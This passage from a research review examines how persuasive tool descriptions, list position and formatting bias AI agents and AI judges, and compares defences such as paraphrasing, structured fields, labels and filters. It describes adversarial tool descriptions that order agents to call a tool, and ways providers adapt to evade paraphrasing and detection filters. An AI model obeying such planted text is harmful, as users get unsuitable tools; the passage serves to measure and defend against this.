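The study also shows why an effect should be reported in percentage points. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary and told the judges to follow a list of criteria, the verdicts moved towards the padded summary by only 9 to 14 points. Another of the study's measures, the share of changed outcomes that moved towards the cue, was 0.90 to 0.97. This share can be high even when few verdicts change, because it leaves out those that stayed the same.

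### Opponents who adapt

An audit with fixed cues is easy to run and repeat, and it shows which cue causes an effect. But it covers only the wordings the auditor thought of, while a real seller can keep trying others, as the search in GEO-Bench did. An adaptive audit therefore includes an opponent that learns from the model's choices.

Yeon and colleagues built such a test for agents that choose tools. A search program picks ten tools from a pool of 300, and the agent calls one of them. A second language model acts as the opponent. It is given the user's request and the agent's last choice. It can add five tools of its own, but it can't change the other tools, the search program or the agent. In the main test, the opponent's tools look attractive but don't do what the user needs. After every choice, the opponent replaces its five tools with new ones designed to be more persuasive. The agent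 passes a trial only if it picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent and Gemma 3 4B as the opponent, the agent passed about 180 of 1,000 trials. Yeon and colleagues turn this count into what they call a certificate. It is the highest pass rate $u$ that is still compatible with the result, in the sense that an agent with that rate would pass $s$ or fewer of $n$ trials only 5% of the time:

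$$P(X \le s \mid n, u) = 0.05$$

Here $u$ is 0.20, so with 95% confidence, the agent's true pass rate in such trials is at most 20%. Without an opponent, the agent picked a suitable tool in 77% of cases.

The certificate shows that the agent is weak, not that it is safe. The first version of the work reported a lower bound instead of an upper bound and described it as the agent's worst-case performance. That claim was too strong, because a cleverer opponent could push the agent below any lower bound measured against the one tested. An upper bound avoids this problem because the worst possible opponent with the same powers does at least as much damage as the one tested, so the agent's pass rate against it is also at most 20%. A company would most like to know its agent's minimum success rate, whatever sellers write, but sampling can't establish this because no sample covers every text a seller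 might think of.

The bound also depends on how many tools the opponent can add, which an auditor has to choose. It was 0.39 with one added tool, 0.20 with five and 0.09 with ten.

With five tools and a single round, the bound was 0.50. Its fall to 0.20 over ten rounds overstates how much the opponent learns, since the agent also has ten chances to make a mistake. Yeon and colleagues give a better idea of the learning in another test, where the opponent improved its tools against one model for ten rounds, then showed them unchanged to a different model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bound was 0.35 to 0.39 with tools developed against three other open models, and 0.47 with those developed against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Learning from feedback thus seems to produce more effective tools, and part of the advantage carries over to models the opponent never saw.

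These figures measure the effect of false claims as well as bias, because some of the planted tools have descriptions that list abilities they lack, and an agent that sees only the description cannot detect this. One was described as an official, verified service for booking meeting rooms but booked nothing. A careful person reading the same list might have chosen it too. Measuring bias alone would require holding the opponent to Wang's rule, under which it may praise the tool but must not say anything checkable about what the tool does.

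The agents were also small models, and nobody has published the same test for the agents of late 2026. The test is practical to run, since 1,000 trials with up to ten rounds took about three and a half hours on four GPUs of a type common in data centres.

Fixed and adaptive tests are most useful together. The results of an adaptive test are hard to compare across models, because each model is tested on different texts, and they rarely show which part of a winning text made it win. But the auditor can try the most successful texts on new tasks, to check that they didn't win by luck, and add the ones that still work to the fixed cues for the next audit.

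## Which defences reduce the effect, and at what cost?

Removing a cue or balancing it out works much better than telling the model to ignore it, which usually changes little. Agent developers, registries and regulators control different parts of the choice, so they can apply different defences. Every defence has a drawback. Some need extra calls to the model, some discard information the user might have wanted, and some wrongly flag honest providers.

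### Instructions to the model

The easiest defence is a sentence in the prompt. Allouah and colleagues told the shopping agents in their mock shop not to let a product's position influence them. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by 3.5 without the instruction and by 2.8 with it. The factor fell from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction removed 17% of the top row's effect on a product's score for Claude, 9% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Gemini.

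Such instructions don't reliably work on judges either. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested all had a position bias, even though every prompt told them to ignore the order.

In the exploratory experiments, Wang added a warning about advertising to the agent's standing instructions, which stated that some tools were commercial partners. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the tool with the sales text 12 points less often, but the other four models showed no clear change. The warning may have been too vague, since it didn't specify which tools were partners.

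Instructions work better when they state what the user wants. When Allouah and colleagues added to the instructions that the user was sensitive to price, the "Overall Pick" badge lost almost all its influence on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and most of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being in the top row still helped a product with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only about half as much. However, the agents also gave ratings 45 to 75% less weight, so this defence suits only users who care mostly about price.

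### Asking in both orders

A developer can remove the effect of order between two options by asking twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the results. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a judge gives answer A when A comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when A comes second. The final probability is

$$\bar{p}_A = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

Suppose answers A and B are identical and the judge always gives 70% to whichever comes first. Then A gets 70% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. Each answer comes first once, so the averaged result favours neither because of its position.

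Asking twice and averaging the answers doubles the cost, and it improves the fairness of verdicts more than their accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed the accuracy of the eight typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly different from zero. Typed decision models cost so little that asking one twice is still far cheaper than asking a typical language model once.

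Most language models used as judges return a verdict without a probability, so the developer needs a rule for verdicts that contradict each other. Soumik's April 2026 comparison of defences treated these cases as ties. The table shows how three defences changed the share of correct verdicts, in percentage points. The chatbot answers come from MT-Bench, where people's votes count as correct. The trick pairs come from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. The combined method presents the answers in both orders and makes the judge reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria.

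| Judge | Both orders: chatbot answers | Both orders: trick pairs | Step by step: chatbot answers | Step by step: trick pairs | Combined: chatbot answers | Combined: trick pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.2 | +13.0 | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.7 | −8.1 |
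| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +4.5 | −13.0 |

Asking each judge in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie made every judge worse on the trick pairs, where a tie is never correct. A judge that picks the better answer in only one order is right half the time, but the rule turns its two verdicts into a wrong tie. The same rule helps a little with chatbot answers, because people often call a tie there themselves. The losses come from the tie rule, so averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders would avoid them.

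Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a judge's score, so it is the safest of the three methods when a developer doesn't know which kind of pair to expect. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, though most of the bias remained. None of the methods reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging. This should remove the markdown cue altogether, but it would also hide formatting that helps readers.

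Splitting a verdict into separate questions seems to help little. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about six criteria, such as accuracy and depth, and averaged the answers. The cues changed 11.3% of these averaged verdicts, compared with 10.9% of verdicts from a single question. Averaging didn't reduce the effect because the cues affected nearly all the criteria alike.

### Longer lists

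With more than two options, a developer can rotate or shuffle the list several times and combine the results. If an agent always calls the first of five tools, each tool gets one vote across five rotations. The developer learns that the agent has no real preference, but still needs another way to choose a tool.

Rankings are easier to combine than single picks. Permutation self-consistency has the model rank a list many times, shuffled randomly each time, and merges the results into one ranking. Nimase and colleagues used a simpler version in their benchmark, taking the median over ten orders. This balances out most of the effect of order, but it costs ten times as much as a single ranking and takes longer unless the calls run in parallel.

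A platform can instead shuffle the list once for each request, at no extra expense. Each user's agent may still favour an option because of its position, but the same seller no longer benefits every time. Wang recommends this to registries. However, a shuffled list no longer shows which options the platform ranks as most relevant, and an agent that reads only the first page may never see the best one.

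### Filtering first, then picking at random

Blankenstein and colleagues separate finding suitable tools from choosing among them, two tasks that an agent normally performs together. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first reads the user's request and lists the tools that can handle it. A program then picks one of these at random for the agent to use, so neither praise for a tool nor its position can influence this pick.

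The first step, the filter, was tested on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Its precision was 0.996, so almost every tool it let through was suitable. Its recall was 0.886, so it left out about 11% of the suitable tools. It produced exactly the right list for 69% of requests.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, position bias fell from 0.42 to 0.08 and bias towards particular providers fell from 0.34 to 0.11, both measured as total variation distance from an even split. The filter may cause part of the remaining bias, because a provider gets no calls when the filter leaves out its tool. The filter's recall fell to 0.77 when only two tools were suitable.

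The main drawback is that a random pick ignores differences in quality. Suppose one translation service fails on 1% of requests and another on 9%. Both can do the job, so both pass the filter, and picking between them at random gives users a failure rate of 5% when 1% was possible. Blankenstein and colleagues treat all suitable tools as equally good, so their results don't show how much quality users would lose. A developer who has records of past failures, speed or price could choose by those instead, and pick at random only when tools are tied.

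Providers can also still game the system. The filter relies on their own descriptions, so a false claim about what a tool can do may get it onto the list. A provider could also register the same tool several times. If four companies have one entry each and a fifth has six, a random pick gives the fifth company 60% of the calls. To prevent this, the registry would have to check for duplicates, or the program would have to pick a company before picking a tool.

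Making the agent itself more random is a much weaker defence. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-3.5 from 0 to 2, the average of the two biases fell only from 0.35 to about 0.29.

### Paraphrasing the descriptions

An agent developer can also have a model rewrite every tool description in neutral language before the agent reads it. Sneh and colleagues tested this against the texts their automated search had produced and against their fixed text, which combines praise with an order to call the tool. They then reran the search with the paraphrasing in place, to look for wording that would survive it. The table shows how often agents picked the tool with the edited description; an even split would be 20%.

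| Agent | Search | Search, paraphrased | Search adapted to paraphrasing | Fixed text | Fixed text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 90% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |

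Paraphrasing removed most of the fixed text's advantage but much less of the advantage from the search. One likely reason is that the search could also change the tool's name, which paraphrasing left unchanged. Another possible reason is that the search produced persuasive claims that look like facts, as its instructions encouraged, and a faithful paraphrase keeps such claims.

A provider who knows about the paraphrasing defence can recover part of what they lose to it, and practically all of it against Qwen and Llama. Testing paraphrasing only on texts that haven't been adapted to it would therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

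Rewriting adds little work if a registry stores the neutral version, because a description needs rewriting only when it changes. The greater risk is that the model drops or distorts a true limit, such as a maximum file size, and makes a suitable tool look unsuitable.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. Suppose a cue misleads each of three judges on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on

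$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

of pairs. If all three make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong on 20% and costs three times as much as one judge.

Soumik cites mixed findings on panels. Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of different models were more reliable, but Ma and colleagues (2025) found that adding more perspectives can amplify some biases.

A mixed panel of judges should work better against biases the judges don't share. Judges from different model families each favour answers from their own family, and some models favour the first answer while others favour the second, so the panel can cancel out both effects. It should help much less against an emotional tone or an invented citation, because all five language models of 2026 penalise the better answer for having either one. Mixing typed decision models with ordinary language models doesn't solve this.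 Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily a cue changes the verdict on each prompt, and these estimates correlate at 0.95 between the two kinds of judge.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* proposes asking a second judge only about the verdicts that a typed decision model is unsure of, which costs less than asking it about every verdict. This would cover most cues, but it would miss many of the verdicts that change because of a tone or citation added to the better answer.

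### Fields instead of sales text

Registries decide how listings look, so they can try to reduce the effect by changing the format. Wang tested this in a second preregistered study, in which one tool had a numeric limit too small for the task and a listing that contained praise. An agent saw both tools' listings as ordinary prose, as structured fields (labelled entries such as "maximum recipients: 500") with the sales text in its own field, or as structured fields alone.

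GPT-5.4-nano picked the adequate tool in 49% of trials when the listings were in prose and in 88% when they contained only fields. The new format and the removal of praise both contribute to this 38-point gain. Wang's main study included listings without praise, which make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Format | With praise | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Structured fields | 75% | 88% |

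How much each change adds depends on which comes first. If the registry introduces fields first, they add about 26 points, and removing the praise adds another 12 or 13. If it removes the praise first, that adds 35 points, and the fields add only about 3. The fields therefore helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of the praise, and a registry would get most of the benefit by deleting the sales text from its existing prose.

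The results for GPT-5.4-mini support the same conclusion. Changing the format alone made no clear difference (−2.5 points), but removing the sales text added 13.1 points. On requests for web search, using fields without sales text raised the share of trials in which mini picked the adequate tool from 58% to 100%.

Even with fields, nano picked the wrong tool in 30% of the trials on file sizes, perhaps because it had to compare megabytes with gigabytes. A registry could avoid such comparisons by stating all limits in the same unit. Fields also reduced the effect of order, cutting nano's preference for the tool listed second from 71 points to 20.

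Wang separated these effects after seeing the data, and the study covers two small models. It also used true limits. In a real registry, providers would have a reason to exaggerate the numbers in the fields, so somebody would have to check them. A registry could check some limits, such as the number of recipients, by sending a test request, but nobody has measured how well checking works or what it costs.

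Registries are well placed to act because individual providers have a strong reason to keep praising their tools. Suppose praise multiplies a tool's odds by $\kappa$ in a registry with two equal tools. A provider who praises while the rival doesn't gets $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$ of the calls instead of half. Measured against that fair share of one half, the gain is

$$\frac{\kappa/(\kappa+1) - 1/2}{1/2} = \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

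If the rival already praises itself, a provider who does the same gains as much as it would by praising alone, because it gets back to half the traffic. Wang estimates that $\kappa$ is about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, so praise is profitable unless it costs more than 92% of the value of a provider's fair share of the traffic with nano, or 82% with mini. Writing a line of praise costs almost nothing. If the registry hides sales text from agents, $\kappa$ is 1 and the gain is zero. The registry can still show the text to people after the agent has chosen.

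### Labels and ratings

In Wang's exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label on the tool with the sales text reduced its share of the choices by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V3, the share fell by 3 points, which was not significant. Star ratings changed the share by 13 to 42 points in all five models. Wang ran these tests in three kinds of application where sales text had worked especially well, so the reductions may be smaller elsewhere. Even with the label, most of the models picked the tool with the sales text more often than the other one.

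A label takes the registry very little effort, but it identifies providers who paid, not those whose descriptions are written to persuade. A provider who pays nothing can therefore write a page of superlatives without being labelled. An honest advertiser with the better tool loses calls because of the label, which also harms users.

### Filters that look for edited text

A platform can try to find the manipulated listings instead of changing every listing. Nimase and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on the edits in their benchmark. The first uses a language model (Qwen2.5-14B) to estimate how likely a description is to contain material meant to influence a ranking system. The second looks for 24 words and 54 phrases that are common in advertising. The third measures perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly.

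A filter that flagged everything would catch every edit, so a fair comparison needs filters with the same rate of false alarms. Nimase and colleagues set the model's threshold so that the model flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share as the keyword filter. The table shows the average gain in rank before filtering and the gain that remains after flagged descriptions are replaced with their original text.

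| Edit | Flagged by the model | Gain before filtering | After the model | After keywords | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Same search, different writer | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Combined rewrite | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Citations | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
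| Statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The two filters, a model and a keyword list, catch different edits. The model misses most combined rewrites, but 74% of them contain a word or phrase from the list. The model does better on statistics, which rarely contain such words. Using both filters removes more than half of the gain from six of the seven edits, but also flags 10% of honest descriptions.

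A perplexity filter does not detect fluent edits, because they are easier to predict than the originals. It detects only the texts optimised on the ranker's weights, which gained almost nothing. Sneh and colleagues found that the perplexities of edited and original tool descriptions also overlapped almost completely. The edited descriptions were much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. But a filter that used both would mostly detect text written by a model, and many honest providers also use models to write their descriptions.

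False alarms outnumber correct ones when few listings are manipulated. In a catalogue of 1,000 listings, 100 of which have the combined rewrite, the model would flag 31 of those and 54 of the 900 honest ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged listings would be honest. Thresholds also don't carry over between catalogues. Nimase and colleagues set one to flag 5% of the originals in four of their collections, and it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth.

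The model may perform worse in practice, because nobody optimised the edits to get past it. The writer in the search was told to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its additions still contained one. A seller who can test descriptions against a filter could keep only those that pass, just as the search kept those that ranked well. A filter is therefore better suited to choosing listings for a person to check than to removing them automatically.

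### Consumer law when the reader is software

Where the law covers these texts, regulators can punish whoever published them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims and publishes guides on endorsements in advertising. Wang also cites staff guidance from 2013 that search engines should distinguish paid results from natural ones. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading claims, false consumer endorsements and search results that conceal payment for a higher rank.

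These rules are meant to protect people, and the US test for deception is whether a claim is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. When an agent reads the claim, the user may never see it. A regulator could argue that falsely stating a limit of 500 recipients still deceives the user, who ends up with a tool that can't send the newsletter. Wang leaves open whether the US guidance covers descriptions written for agents.

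Praise is harder to regulate than false claims. US law tolerates puffery, exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would take literally, and the EU directive makes a similar exception. Both rules assume that readers discount such language, but many agents don't, so "world-class" can decide a sale without being a lie. Extending the law to such phrases would also restrict ordinary advertising to people, so a rule about what registries may show to agents might be easier to justify.

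Disclosure rules also have a practical gap, because a label that appears only on the visible page doesn't reach an agent that receives the products as plain data. For these agents, the label has to be part of the data.

### The defences compared

| Cue | Defence | Measured effect | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Instruction to ignore it | Removes 9 to 36% of the top row's effect | Almost none | Most of the effect |
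| Order of two options | Average over both orders | Removes the effect | Twice the calls | All other cues |
| Order of a longer list | Combine several shuffled lists | Balances out most of the effect | One call per order | Options that the agent never sees |
| Order and wording | Filter, then random pick | Position bias falls from 0.42 to 0.08 | One extra call; ignores quality | False claims, duplicate entries |
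| Praise and orders to call the tool | Neutral paraphrase | Fixed text falls from 38–90% to 20–38% of choices | One rewrite per description | Names, and providers who adapt |
| Praise | Structured fields without sales text | Nano's correct picks rise from 49% to 88% | Collecting and checking the data | False values |
| Paid promotion | "Sponsored" label | 26 to 34 points less in four of five models | Honest advertisers lose calls | Unpaid praise |
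| Optimised text | Model and keyword filters together | Leave 7 to 52% of the gain | 10% false alarms | Sellers who test against the filter |
| Markdown | Step-by-step reasoning | Preference falls from 0.76 to 0.60 and from 0.68 to 0.49 | Longer replies | Most of the preference |
| Preference for the judge's own family | Mixed panel | Not measured for this cue | One call per judge | Biases that all the judges share |
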